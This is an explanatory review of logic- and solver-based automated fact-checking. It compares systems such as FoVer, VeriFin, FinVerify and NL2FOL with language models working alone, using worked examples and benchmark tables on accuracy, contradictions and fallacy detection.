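The most tempting mistake is to report "undetermined" as "false". Ordinary databases encourage it because they follow the closed-world assumption, under which anything they don't contain is false. This assumption works for an airline's list of bookings. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) shows how it fails with a table of foods and their allergens. A search for gluten-free products returns soy sauce because the table doesn't list gluten for it, but soy sauce may contain gluten.

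Fact-checking programs can reject true claims if they treat a missing link as evidence of falsehood. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* reports that 71% of the people in Freebase, a large knowledge graph, had no recorded place of birth. Such a program would have rejected those people's true birthplaces.

The open-world assumption makes refutation harder. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) uses the example of whether Bob Dylan wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu. Even if a graph lists 500 of his songs, the answer has to be "maybe", however absurd the idea, unless the graph names a different composer.

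A checker can also refute a claim if somebody vouches that a list is complete. Suppose a post says that the mayor sat on the council in the 1990s, and her name is not on the archive's list of the 40 councillors from that decade. The list alone leaves the claim undetermined. If the archivist confirms that nobody is missing, the checker can add this premise:

∀x (Councillor(x) → x = c1 ∨ x = c2 ∨ ... ∨ x = c40)

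One premise is "every councillor is one of these forty people". The checker also needs premises stating that the mayor is none of the forty, because a solver does not automatically treat different names as different people. With these premises, the solver refutes the claim.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes ways to treat some parts of a database as complete and others as open. One shortcut is to assume that if the database gives one value for a relation, it gives them all. That is reasonable for birthplaces but not for employers, because a database that lists one of a person's employers may well omit the others.

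### One claim, two official series

Suppose the city's statistical office publishes two unemployment series, an unadjusted one that gives the rate as measured and a seasonally adjusted one that removes the usual yearly pattern. The mayor took office in July, when summer jobs keep unemployment low. In the latest month, the season makes no difference to the rate.

| Series | Rate at t0 | Rate at t1 | Ratio | Twice the starting rate | Solver's answer |
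|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.05 | 4.2% | Proved |
| Seasonally adjusted | 2.4% | 4.3% | 1.79 | 4.8% | Refuted |

The solver is right both times, but the choice of series determines the verdict, as do the other choices of scope that a post leaves open. A checker that tests the claim against both series can report that it holds for the raw figures and fails after seasonal adjustment, which is more useful to readers than either verdict alone.

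The proof from the unadjusted series is also fragile. Offices round their figures, so 2.1 stands for anything from 2.05 to 2.15, and 4.3 for anything from 4.25 to 4.35. The true ratio could be as low as 1.98 or as high as 2.12. If the premises state these ranges instead of exact numbers, the solver can prove neither the claim nor its negation, and the answer becomes "undetermined". The refutation from the adjusted series still holds, because the largest possible ratio there is about 1.85. Surveys usually have margins of error much wider than rounding, so a checker that treats published rates as exact will give definite answers too often for claims near a threshold.

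A careless translation can also make the premises contradict each other. If the language model writes both series as u(m, t), the premises contain both u(m, t0) = 2.1 and u(m, t0) = 2.4, but a function can have only one value at each point.

### When the premises contradict each other

In classical logic, which most solvers use, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one source says that the bridge is open and another says that it is not. If the bridge is open, then "the bridge is open or the mayor has resigned" is also true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part. But the second source says the bridge is not open, so the mayor must have resigned. The same steps would prove any other statement.

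Conflicts between sources are common. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for 3,180 claims already rated clearly true or false. GPT-4 judged that the top ten results for 611 of them, about 19%, included both supporting and refuting pages. Human reviewers confirmed the conflict for 287. Claims without a settled rating may well produce more conflicts.

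One remedy is to have the solver find a minimal conflicting set, a group of statements that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped. Suppose a checker has five reports about a warehouse fire:

- The fire service says the fire started at 14:00.
- The hospital says its ambulance reached the warehouse at 13:50.
- A witness says the ambulance arrived after the fire started.
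- The police say three people were hurt.
- A newspaper says at least two people were hurt.

No two of these reports contradict each other, but the first three cannot all be true. The solver can identify those three without discarding the others, so the checker can still prove that at least two people were hurt. The solver cannot determine which of the three is wrong. Kekatos and colleagues warn that the conflict may come from the formulas rather than the evidence, as it did when two unemployment series shared one symbol.

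Other logics tolerate contradictions by giving up at least one step of the argument about the bridge. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) built a reasoner on such a logic and used a language model as its source of basic facts. They use separate prompts to test whether the model can verify a statement and whether it can refute it. In their demonstration, the user enters that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, and the program infers that Socrates is mortal. When the user then enters that Socrates is a pig, the language model refutes this, and the program records a conflict about that one statement without deriving nonsense from it.

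Allen and colleagues proved that the reasoner stays sound whatever the language model answers, but those answers can still be false. They tested the prompts on 800 question-and-answer pairs, using GPT-4o and five other models of its generation. The larger models both verified and refuted the same pair in about 30% of cases, and did neither in about 11%. These contradictions came from the models themselves, not from disagreement between sources, which is a good reason not to take premises from a language model's memory.

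Tolerating a conflict doesn't settle it. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* gives the example of Alice, who sees a blue cube on a table, and Bob, who stands beside her and says the object is an orange sphere. Deduction alone cannot determine who is right, so the checker needs some reason to trust one of them more.

Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, express such reasons as numbers. Each fact gets a weight between 0 and 1, the average of five signals: whether the source signed the fact digitally, the source's reputation, how recent the fact is, how complete the record of its origin is, and how many independent sources confirm it. The checker compares the highest weight for the claim, W+, with the highest weight against it, W−. It reports "verified" if W+ is above 0.5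 and exceeds W− by more than 0.3, "falsified" if the reverse holds, and "indeterminate" otherwise, including when there is no evidence.

One of their test claims was that NSAIDs, a common class of painkillers, are safe for people with chronic kidney disease. An unsigned health blog supported the claim with a weight of 0.244, and the European Medicines Agency contradicted it with a weight of 0.739, so the program reported "falsified". In an invented case with closer weights, 0.914 and 0.890, the rule gives "indeterminate". Across 50 medical claims, the program verified 30, falsified 1 and left 19 indeterminate. This shows that the method runs but not that it is accurate, because Farrugia and Dingli set the reputation scores by hand, built the small database themselves, and did not compare the verdicts with independent ones.

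Weights would not help with the unemployment claim. Both series come from the same office, with the same signature and reputation, so their weights would be nearly equal and the checker would report "indeterminate", even though the series measure different things and do not conflict.

### Arguments that attack other arguments

In classical logic, new information never withdraws a conclusion. If a set of premises proves a claim, a larger set that includes them proves it too. Fact-checkers often reason differently and drop a conclusion when they learn something that undermines it. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced argumentation frameworks, which model this kind of reasoning as a graph in which arguments attack one another. Here is a small one about the unemployment claim:

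- A: Unemployment has doubled, because the unadjusted rate rose from 2.1% to 4.3%.
- B: That comparison is unfair, because July is always a low month in this city. (B attacks A.)
- C: July is no longer a low month, because the holiday resort that hired summer staff has closed. (C attacks B.)
- D: The resort reopened before the mayor took office. (D attacks C.)

A simple procedure solves the graph. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Nothing attacks D, so the procedure accepts D and rejects C. B then has no remaining attacker, so the procedure accepts B and rejects A. Without D, it would accept C, reject B and accept A. Whether it accepts the argument for the claim therefore depends on a single fact about a resort. Rejecting A leaves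 the claim unsupported but does not refute it.

If two sources contradict each other, each attacks the other and the procedure accepts neither. Dung also defined more permissive rules, under which the same graph has two acceptable positions, one for each source. Whichever rules are used, somebody has to decide which arguments exist and which attack which. A language model doing this can miss a good objection or invent one that doesn't hold up.

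Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, grade arguments instead of accepting or rejecting them. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a trained model gives each a score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines the scores. If the supporting arguments score s1, s2 and so on, their combined strength is

S = 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)...

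The combined strength of the attacking arguments, T, works the same way. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5, and its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5(S − T). A result of 1/3 or less means "false", 2/3 or more means "true", and anything between means "uncertain".

For example, two supporting arguments that score 0.6 and 0.5 combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If one attacking argument scores 0.5, the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, which counts as "uncertain". If the attacking argument scored 0.4 instead, the strength would be 0.70 and the verdict "true". A small change in one score can change the verdict, but a reader can see which score caused the change.

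Freedman and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen3-8B. Their best version labelled 67.7% of 750 claims correctly, compared with 65.9% for the best version that answered directly. On 1,746 real-world claims it did slightly worse than direct answering. Showing the reasoning therefore had little effect on accuracy, but the scores given to the arguments may not be sensible. The scoring model behind the 67.7% result was worse than the untrained language model at ranking arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. The arguments also come from the language model's memory, and Freedman and colleagues leave the use of retrieved evidence to future work.

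### Errors before the solver runs

Suppose a checker picks out the right claim in 95% of posts, translates it faithfully in 90%, and finds the right evidence in 85%. If the errors are independent, all three stages succeed for about 73% of posts (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85), and even a perfect solver cannot raise that figure. Some of the remaining 27% will still get the right label by luck, so the checker's measured accuracy can be higher than its share of well-founded verdicts.

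Errors are probably not independent, because a vague post makes every stage harder. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the overall figure rises to 85%, and if they never overlap, it falls to 70%. Better evidence would help most in this example. Raising the evidence stage from 85% to 95% gives about 81% overall, while perfecting the choice of claim gives only about 77%. The assumed 90% for translation may be too high. Farrugia and Dingli's translator, an older and smaller model, produced a well-formed formula for each of their medical claims, but only 42% of the formulas exactly matched the reference translation.

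The evidence stage is also the hardest to measure, because nobody has a full list of what a search should have found. In the first hours after an event, the knowledge graph has no entry, the statistical office has no figure, and many early reports copy one another. The right answer to most claims is then "undetermined", and the checker should timestamp that answer and recheck the claim later. Giving more weight to recent sources can cause errors, because the newest reports are often the least checked.

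Missing counter-evidence is harder to notice. A proof from true premises holds regardless of what other evidence exists, but a missing document may show that a premise is false or that a second unemployment series exists. Kekatos and colleagues propose that a checker state its coverage in a form that software can monitor. For example, it could state that it considered every qualifying document in a named set of sources up to a given date, though no checker can guarantee this for the whole web.

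Someone can mislead a checker by planting a false premise, without tampering with the solver. A digital signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. Farrugia and Dingli use the highest weight on each side instead of the sum so that an attacker gains nothing by adding many weak sources. However, this lets one trusted source decide a verdict even when it is mistaken. They leave out sources that share an origin when counting confirmations, so five websites repeating one press release don't count as five.

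In Ge and colleagues' experiments, discarding distrusted sources altogether barely changed accuracy, and they warn that it can remove the counter-evidence a checker needs. Keeping the documents and giving the language model background on each source when it answered worked better, though the gains were modest. A logic-based checker can also label each premise with its source. Many solvers can list the premises a proof used, so a person who suspects planted evidence can start with those instead of reading everything the search returned.

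## Comparing the checker with a language model working alone

A language model can judge the unemployment post without a formula or a solver. Given the city's two series, it can compare 4.3% with twice 2.1% and explain the result in English. A logic-based checker uses the same kind of model to translate the post into a formula, then adds stages that can fail. These extra stages are worthwhile only if the checker makes fewer mistakes than the model alone, or if people can verify its answers more easily. Researchers have mostly measured accuracy, often against weak baselines.

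### Reasoning programs and predicates

ProgramFC, a 2023 system, had a language model write a short program for each claim. *Program-Guided Refinement with Debate*, by Xue, Liu and colleagues, describes the three kinds of step in these programs. A Question step looks up something the claim leaves open, a Verify step judges a smaller claim, and a Predict step combines the judgements. For the claim that Elon Musk and the CEO of Facebook both left Harvard without finishing their degrees, a program would look up who runs Facebook, verify the statement about Musk, verify the same statement about that CEO, and predict "true" only if both held.

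A reader can see which step determined the verdict, but the steps can be wrong because a language model both writes the program and answers the questions in it. Xue and colleagues added two models that criticise the program and a third that rewrites it. Their explanations scored 42 to 43 percentage points higher than ProgramFC's on sentence-level faithfulness. That is about 3.3 times ProgramFC's score, which was therefore below 20%.

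FOLK, also from 2023, splits a claim into first-order predicates, looks each one up on Google or Wikipedia, and has a language model judge them. Asghari, Lakshmanan and colleagues point out two weaknesses in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Cost-Effective First-Order Logic Reformulation*. FOLK treats every claim as a list of predicates joined by "and", so it can't express "or" or "some". It also checks each predicate without using what it found for the others, so a claim that one person runs Facebook and left Harvard without a degree could pass because of two different people.

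Their own system, FOLD-CoVe, has a strong model write the claim as a formula and then turn the formula back into plain English. A cheaper model judges the rewritten claim in a single step. The system uses no solver, and the formula serves only to make the claim more explicit. The rewriting can also alter the claim, as in one of their worked examples, where "by 2026" became "in 2026".

Asghari and colleagues tested the three systems on 4,000 claims from HOVER, a dataset where each claim needs evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. GPT-4 Turbo translated, Llama 3 70B judged, and the systems received the relevant passages. The score is an average over the two labels, and guessing would score about 0.5 if the labels were balanced.

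| System | Two articles | Three articles | Four articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| FOLK | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| FOLD-CoVe | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

FOLK's scores are no better than guessing. This may be partly because the test used a weaker model for judging than for writing the formulas, whereas FOLK normally uses a single model throughout. More importantly, Asghari and colleagues did not test Llama on the original, unrewritten claims, so their results show that FOLD-CoVe beats two other logic-inspired systems, but not that logic helps. Replacing the judge with GPT-4 Turbo raised the two-article score to 0.78, a gain that did not come from logic. They also give no cost figures, although low cost is the main selling point.

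### Adding a solver

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) compares a language model combined with a solver to the model working alone. FoVer checks whether the conclusion of a piece of reasoning, such as a chatbot's step-by-step answer, follows. A language model writes a small program containing the stated premises, definitions of the terms, and any unstated common knowledge the argument relies on. Z3, a widely used solver, then tests the conclusion and its negation.

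The program stops if the stated premises contradict one another, and it drops definitions that conflict with them. It also stops if the conclusion already appears among the definitions or the common knowledge, a flaw that made many of GPT-5's proofs worthless in the experiments by Kim and colleagues.

Pei and colleagues tested FoVer on four samples of 120 to 203 items each. One comes from ProofWriter, which consists of artificial rules and facts, and another from FOLIO, which contains more natural logic problems written by people. The other two contain language models' answers to questions from StrategyQA and MuSiQue, and people labelled whether the logic in each answer holds. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, with common knowledge allowed.

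| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with FoVer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5 | 89.5 | 54.5 | 91.0 |
| FOLIO | 72.4 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| StrategyQA answers | 79.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |
| MuSiQue answers | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 |

The solver helped enormously with the artificial puzzles and made no real difference on FOLIO. On the two sets of real answers, it raised accuracy on one and lowered it on the other. StrategyQA questions are vaguer, and GPT-4o's programs for them ran only 71.7% of the time. Pei and colleagues counted every crash as a wrong answer, but the programs that ran were right 82.6% of the time. A builder could use the plain model's answer after a crash. If that model were as accurate on those items as on the rest, the combination would reach about 82%, hardly better than the plain model's 79%.

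On the MuSiQue answers, the checker improved on the model alone by accepting good reasoning that the model had rejected. Models working alone sometimes confused whether an argument was logical with whether its facts were true, a mistake a solver cannot make. The solver's results also revealed errors in the tests, including ProofWriter questions labelled "unknown" that can be answered from the rules. When the solver's answers to those questions are counted as right, every ProofWriter program that ran gave a correct result.

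FoVer doesn't check facts, and its common knowledge comes from the language model's memory. Pei and colleagues leave adding retrieved documents to future work. They call FoVer's cost "notable" because the prompts are long, but they don't give a figure.

### Checking the links between facts

A checker that looks only at individual facts misses faulty links between them. *LOREFACT* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Because Mars has a smaller mass than Earth, it rotates slower than Earth." Mars does have a smaller mass and rotate more slowly, but its mass is not the reason.

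GPT-4o wrote 1,080 texts on 36 topics, with instructions to include faulty links. Graduate students labelled 5,706 links as causal, conditional, temporal or concessive ("although ..."), and as true or false. Two annotators agreed 92% of the time. The checking system finds sentences that contain a link, names its type, searches Google for evidence, and has five language models vote on whether the link holds. It uses no solver, which is reasonable because checking a link such as "mass determines rotation" requires knowledge of physics.

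The system found 80% of the links, while three existing fact-checkers found 1% to 3%. On 50 political statements from PolitiFact, the system found 94% and the others found 22% to 52%. These figures count the links each system found, whether or not it judged them correctly.

Judging whether the links were true was harder. Where the system had named the type of link correctly, it was right about its truth 73.7% of the time. But 4,429 of the 5,706 links are false, because Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for faulty ones, so a program that called every link false would score about 78%. The voting models also missed overstatements, such as the claim that seasonal temperature differences would "completely disappear" if the Earth's axis were not tilted. Xie and colleagues emphasise that their system gave the texts an average factuality score of 59, compared with about 90 from the other checkers.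 A lower score is fairer for texts full of planted errors, but it doesn't show that the system marked down the right sentences.

Checking one text of about 800 words took roughly 110 calls to language models and cost $0.32. By the paper's formula, the unemployment post, a single sentence with two facts and one link, would need 11 calls. The paper did not test the obvious cheap alternative of asking one strong model to read the text and list its faulty inferences.

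### Financial filings

The strongest results for solvers come from company accounts, where both the facts and the rules are recorded. American companies file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels every figure with a name, period and unit and specifies which items add up to which totals.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks a language model's answer to a question such as what Apple's operating expenses were in its 2025 financial year. A second model call proposes the items, period and formula needed to answer it. Ordinary software then looks up the filed figures ($34,550 million for research and development, $27,601 million for selling and administration) and checks the formula against the filing, the question or a list of standard definitions. Z3 tests whether the answer matches their total, $62,151 million, within rounding. If the software can't establish a figure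 or the formula, it gives no verdict.

VeriFin judged 92 wrong answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave on a set of 600 questions. It accepted none of them, while four rival methods accepted between 6 and 92. Kekatos and colleagues describe this as 600 incorrect claims, but 600 is the number of questions. The counts Hall and colleagues publish for three of the answering models also show the drawback of this caution.

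| Model that answered | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 231 | 304 | 63 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 92 | 455 | 46 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 560 | 37 | 0 |

VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's 600 answers, and 37 of those rejections were mistakes. Accepting every answer unchecked would have been right 597 times, while VeriFin's verdicts were right 563 times. Hall and colleagues traced some of the false rejections to errors made before the solver ran, such as choosing the wrong period or misreading a financial quantity. In one case the software tested a correct 2025 figure against the filing for 2026. A fact-checker who published "refuted" whenever such a system rejected a claim would wrongly accuse many accurate people, and the share of accusations that were unfair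 would rise as the people or models being checked became more accurate.

The checker was more useful on two other collections, where GPT-5.5 made more mistakes. A language model acting as judge accepted 9 wrong answers out of 67 questions on one and 31 out of 403 on the other. VeriFin accepted none, but it gave no verdict on 20 of the 67 questions and 80 of the 403.

The checker's advantage may come more from the filed facts than from the solver. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the same 600 questions by recomputing the totals directly, without Z3. In 596 decisions, it accepted one wrong answer and rejected 17 correct ones. A calculator can check a sum as well as a solver can. On two collections that supplied only a passage and a table, with no filed facts, the answers FinVerify accepted were about as reliable as those a language-model judge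 accepted (89.0% correct against 85.2% on one, and 92.1% against 93.1% on the other). FinVerify still rejected far fewer correct answers than the judge did (46 against 333, and 13 against 338), although it declined to give a verdict more often.

Company policies are another area with written rules. Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks, which translate a policy document into logic and test a chatbot's answers against it. The advertised accuracy figures come from Amazon itself, so buyers should repeat the test on their own policies. Political claims rarely come with a document like a filing or a policy, though claims about budgets and official statistics sometimes do.

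### Language models with search

The main alternative to a logic-based checker is a current language model that can search the web and use other tools. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) tested how much evidence alone improves the fact-checking of a small model, GPT-4o mini. The test used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a collection based on Wikipedia, and scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. The model scored 0.80 from memory, 0.83 with facts from a knowledge graph, and 0.91 with web search. A version that tried the graph first and searched the web only when the graph lacked evidence scored 0.93. None of these versions used a solver, and adding one could have raised the best score only slightly.

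Kolli and colleagues had removed every claim labelled "not enough information". When they put such claims back, accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. Some of the fall is due to questionable labels. Human annotators reviewed 150 claims that were labelled undecidable in FEVER but for which the system had found evidence. For over 70% of these claims, at least one annotator thought the evidence was sufficient. Still, the system has no proper way to report that evidence is missing, while a solver does so automatically when it proves neither the claim nor its negation.

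Those tests used models that are now well out of date. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes a much newer set-up. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, tuned an AI agent on a couple of hundred examples and left it to check 82 photos from X overnight. One fake photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game. The agent found an interview suggesting that they met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would go on sale in June 2005.

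A solver could easily confirm the last step, that a photo taken in 2004 can't show a product released in 2005. The hard part was noticing the boxes and thinking to look up the release date, which no formula helps with. Caulfield called the checks brilliant and predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising a process like this. This assessment of their quality is his own, without an error rate, and he says humans still need to validate the results. Some of the checks also relied on earlier fact-checks of the same picture.

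Agents with tools do much worse in some settings. Guan and colleagues examined 357 answers to financial questions from agents running on five different models, and 190 were wrong. A language model sorted the errors by cause, without human validation. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only 2 to arithmetic or accounting rules, so rechecking the agents' sums would have caught almost none of the errors.

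FinVerify, which also checks sources, dates, units and definitions, accepted 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while a language-model judge accepted 120. But FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, while the judge accepted 155. Which is better depends on whether a false approval or a false alarm does more harm. The results probably overstate FinVerify's performance somewhat, because Guan and colleagues designed its checks around the errors in this collection.

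Better models make fewer factual and reasoning errors for a solver to catch, but they also write better formulas. GPT-4o's programs crashed so often that FoVer did poorly on the StrategyQA answers, and a current model might write programs that nearly always run. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

### What a proof adds

Even if the two approaches were equally accurate, a proof would provide something a label does not, which Kekatos and colleagues call a warrant. This is a record, separate from the verdict, that states what was guaranteed and on what grounds, and that other people can check. For the unemployment post, the warrant would contain the formula, the two figures with their source and definition, and the proof. Anyone could rerun the check with a different solver. If the statistical office later revised the starting rate from 2.1% to 2.2%, a program could find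 every published verdict that used the old figure and recompute it. The verdict on this post would change, because twice 2.2 is 4.4.

The code of the International Fact-Checking Network, quoted by Kekatos and colleagues, similarly requires sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate" the work. Caulfield's agent partly meets this standard because it links its statements to sources, but readers have to redo the reasoning in their heads. That is easy for the photo and the Xbox boxes but much harder for a claim that rests on six documents and a chain of definitions. A proof is most useful for these harder claims, provided that the formulas are faithful.

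Few people have built such systems for fact-checking. Of the 121 works published up to the end of August 2026 that Kekatos and colleagues reviewed, only 30 apply formal methods directly to misinformation or related problems. Another 57 describe techniques from other fields that could be adapted, and the remaining 34 are background, such as standards and surveys. They found the works by following citations instead of screening a complete list, so the counts are approximate.

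They also explain why the advantage of a proof rarely appears in published scores. The standard collections, including FEVER, HOVER and QuanTemp, supply claims and correct labels but no correct derivations, so a system that proves its verdict scores the same as one that guesses the same label. OpenFactCheck, a toolkit with a public ranking of fact-checkers, reports accuracy, speed and cost, and a solver usually makes a system slower and more expensive. Kekatos and colleagues suggest adding a score for valid derivations to OpenFactCheck's evaluation tool, which already accepts outside checkers.

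### A test that could settle the question

A fair comparison would give every system the same claims, evidence, search tools and up-to-date language model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model judge lacked some of the filings that FinVerify used, so some of its errors may reflect missing documents. The test needs three versions: the model with the evidence, the same model with the ability to write ordinary code for calculations, and the full logic-based checker. Without the second version, the solver would be credited for arithmetic that any program can do.

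The test should use real claims made after the model's training data ends, because a model may remember published fact-checks of older claims. The evidence supplied should leave some claims undetermined. Each true claim should be paired with an altered version, to catch cases where a system silently corrects a claim instead of checking it as written.

Every system must be able to decline to answer, and the comparison should use the same refusal rate for each. VeriFin had a clean record on the 403 questions but declined to answer 80 of them, while the judge had to answer them all. If the judge could have skipped the 80 answers it was least sure of, it might have avoided many of its 31 wrong acceptances. The comparison should also count false approvals and false accusations separately.

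To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 3%, the test would need about 1,500 claims per system, or somewhat fewer if all the systems judged the same claims. FoVer's samples of 120 to 203 items are large enough to detect its 46-point gain on ProofWriter but not a two-point difference.

The comparison should also test how well people can catch each system's mistakes. Researchers could give fact-checkers a batch of verdicts, some of them wrong, with either a proof and its premises or the model's own explanation and links. They could then measure how many of the wrong verdicts the fact-checkers catch and how long they take. If proofs don't help people find errors, only better accuracy would justify using the solver.

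## Detecting fallacies in arguments

The unemployment post uses the word "so" to connect the statistic that unemployment has doubled to the accusation that the mayor's policies are destroying jobs. To examine that step, a checker has to treat the post as an argument and test whether the premise supports the conclusion.

Lalwani and colleagues built NL2FOL (short for "natural language to first-order logic"), a program that uses a solver to detect fallacies. They also ran the same language models without the solver, which makes it possible to see what the solver adds.

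### From an argument to a counterexample

Their main example is about someone who met a tall man who loved cheese and now believes that all tall people like cheese. NL2FOL handles it in six steps:

1. A language model splits the argument into a premise (a tall man loved to eat cheese) and a conclusion (all tall people like cheese).
2. It lists the things involved, which are a man, people and cheese, and works out how they relate. The man is one of the people, so the premise is about some person and the conclusion is about everybody.
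3. It lists the properties: being tall, loving something and liking something.
4. It adds background knowledge by taking the properties in pairs and asking whether one implies the other. Here it adds that anyone who loves cheese likes it, and that anyone who likes cheese loves it.
5. It combines all this into one formula, with c for cheese.
6. Ordinary software negates the formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for a situation that makes the negation true.

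The formula is:

[∀x (Love(x, c) → Like(x, c)) ∧ ∀x (Like(x, c) → Love(x, c)) ∧ ∃x (Tall(x) ∧ Love(x, c))] → ∀y (Tall(y) → Like(y, c))

In English, the formula means that if the people who love cheese are exactly the people who like it, and some tall person loves cheese, then every tall person likes cheese. Its negation is true in any situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The solver finds one with two tall people, John, who loves and likes cheese, and Jane, who does neither. A language model then explains this counterexample in plain English.

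A reader learns more from the counterexample, Jane, than from the label "faulty generalisation", because Jane shows what the arguer overlooked. But nobody checks the background knowledge added to the formula. One of the two added rules is false, since plenty of people like cheese without loving it. That does no harm here because Jane is a counterexample with or without the rule, but in another argument a false rule could lead the system to judge a bad inference valid.

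More often the program misses a rule it needs. Given the argument that two dogs are fighting in a field and must therefore be outside, it failed to add the rule that anything in a field is outside, and reported a fallacy. It also wrongly reported a fallacy in the argument that a woman sitting on a park bench must be in a park. That inference needs two properties together (she is sitting on something, and the thing is a park bench), but NL2FOL only checks whether one property implies another. Of 100 wrong answers that Lalwani and colleagues traced to their causes, 54 came from adding background knowledge, 19 from splitting the argument, 13 from listing the properties, and 13 from writing the final formula. The remaining one was due to a wrong label in the test data.

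Errors in splitting an argument into premise and conclusion can also cause a system to miss fallacies. "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet" implies a conclusion but gives no separate premise. NL2FOL used the same statement as both premise and conclusion, so the solver classified the argument as valid, as it would any circular argument.

### Results with and without the solver

Lalwani and colleagues took fallacies from quiz websites and climate news, and mixed each set with an equal number of valid examples. Precision is the share of flagged items that were fallacies, recall is the share of fallacies that the program flagged, and F1 combines the two.

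| Fallacies from | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz websites | GPT-4o alone | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Quiz websites | GPT-4o with NL2FOL | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Climate news | GPT-4o alone | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Climate news | GPT-4o with NL2FOL | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o alone did far better than the pipeline on the quiz fallacies, perhaps because it had seen the quizzes in its training data, as Lalwani and colleagues suspect. On climate news, the pipeline caught almost twice as many fallacies as GPT-4o alone. The solver contributed to the pipeline's performance. When GPT-4o judged the finished formulas instead, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on climate news and from 0.78 to 0.66 on the quizzes. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would probably do better both alone and in the pipeline.

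The valid examples are a bigger problem than the age of the models. They came from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which crowd workers wrote sentences to go with photo captions. In a typical pair, a boy is jumping on a skateboard on a red bridge, and therefore he is doing a skateboarding trick. These pairs don't resemble arguments about climate policy, so a program could score well on the climate test just by separating climate news from photo descriptions. The test contained no good arguments about the climate, so its scores don't show how often NL2FOL would label one fallacious.

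Classifying even these simple pairs depended heavily on background knowledge. Switching off the step that supplies it raised recall on climate news to 0.94 but lowered precision to 0.54, which means the solver rejected about 80% of the valid pairs. NL2FOL therefore depends on its least reliable step to recognise valid arguments.

### When most arguments are fine

Half the items in the test were fallacies. The share on a real platform is unknown but probably much lower, which would make a flag less reliable. NL2FOL's precision and recall of 0.80 on the balanced test mean that it flags 80% of fallacies and 20% of valid arguments. GPT-4o alone flags 42% of fallacies and about 2.2% of valid arguments. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 arguments were fallacious, NL2FOL would flag 80 fallacies and 180 valid arguments, while GPT-4o would flag 42 fallacies and about 20 valid arguments.

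| Method | Fallacies flagged (of 100) | Good arguments flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NL2FOL | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42 | about 20 | 68% |

The pipeline had the better F1 score, but more than two thirds of its flags would be wrong. If a platform shows flags directly to the public, GPT-4o alone is the safer choice, although about a third of its flags would still be wrong. If human reviewers check the flags first, the pipeline would give them 38 more real fallacies, but they would have to read 260 arguments instead of 62.

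These figures probably overstate the pipeline's performance, because the 20% false-alarm rate comes from photo captions. If NL2FOL rejected half of the good arguments people actually make, it would wrongly flag 450 of the 900, and only 15% of its flags would be correct.

### Why an invalid argument may still be a good one

One reason to expect many false alarms on real arguments is that people leave out premises they expect others to share, as in the earlier argument that Juan is a bachelor and therefore not married. Logicians call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* (2002), which describes software for drawing the structure of arguments, discussed the difficulties that enthymemes cause.

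Many good arguments only make their conclusions likely. "The bus has been late every day this month, so it will be late tomorrow" is sensible, but adding facts about the past can't make it valid. A solver will always find a counterexample in which the bus arrives on time.

Some researchers nevertheless define fallacies in terms of validity. In *MAFALDA*, a collection of texts for testing fallacy detectors, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) call an argument a fallacy if its "premises do not entail the conclusion". Read strictly, this definition makes the argument about the bus a fallacy, along with most reasoning in medicine, law and journalism.

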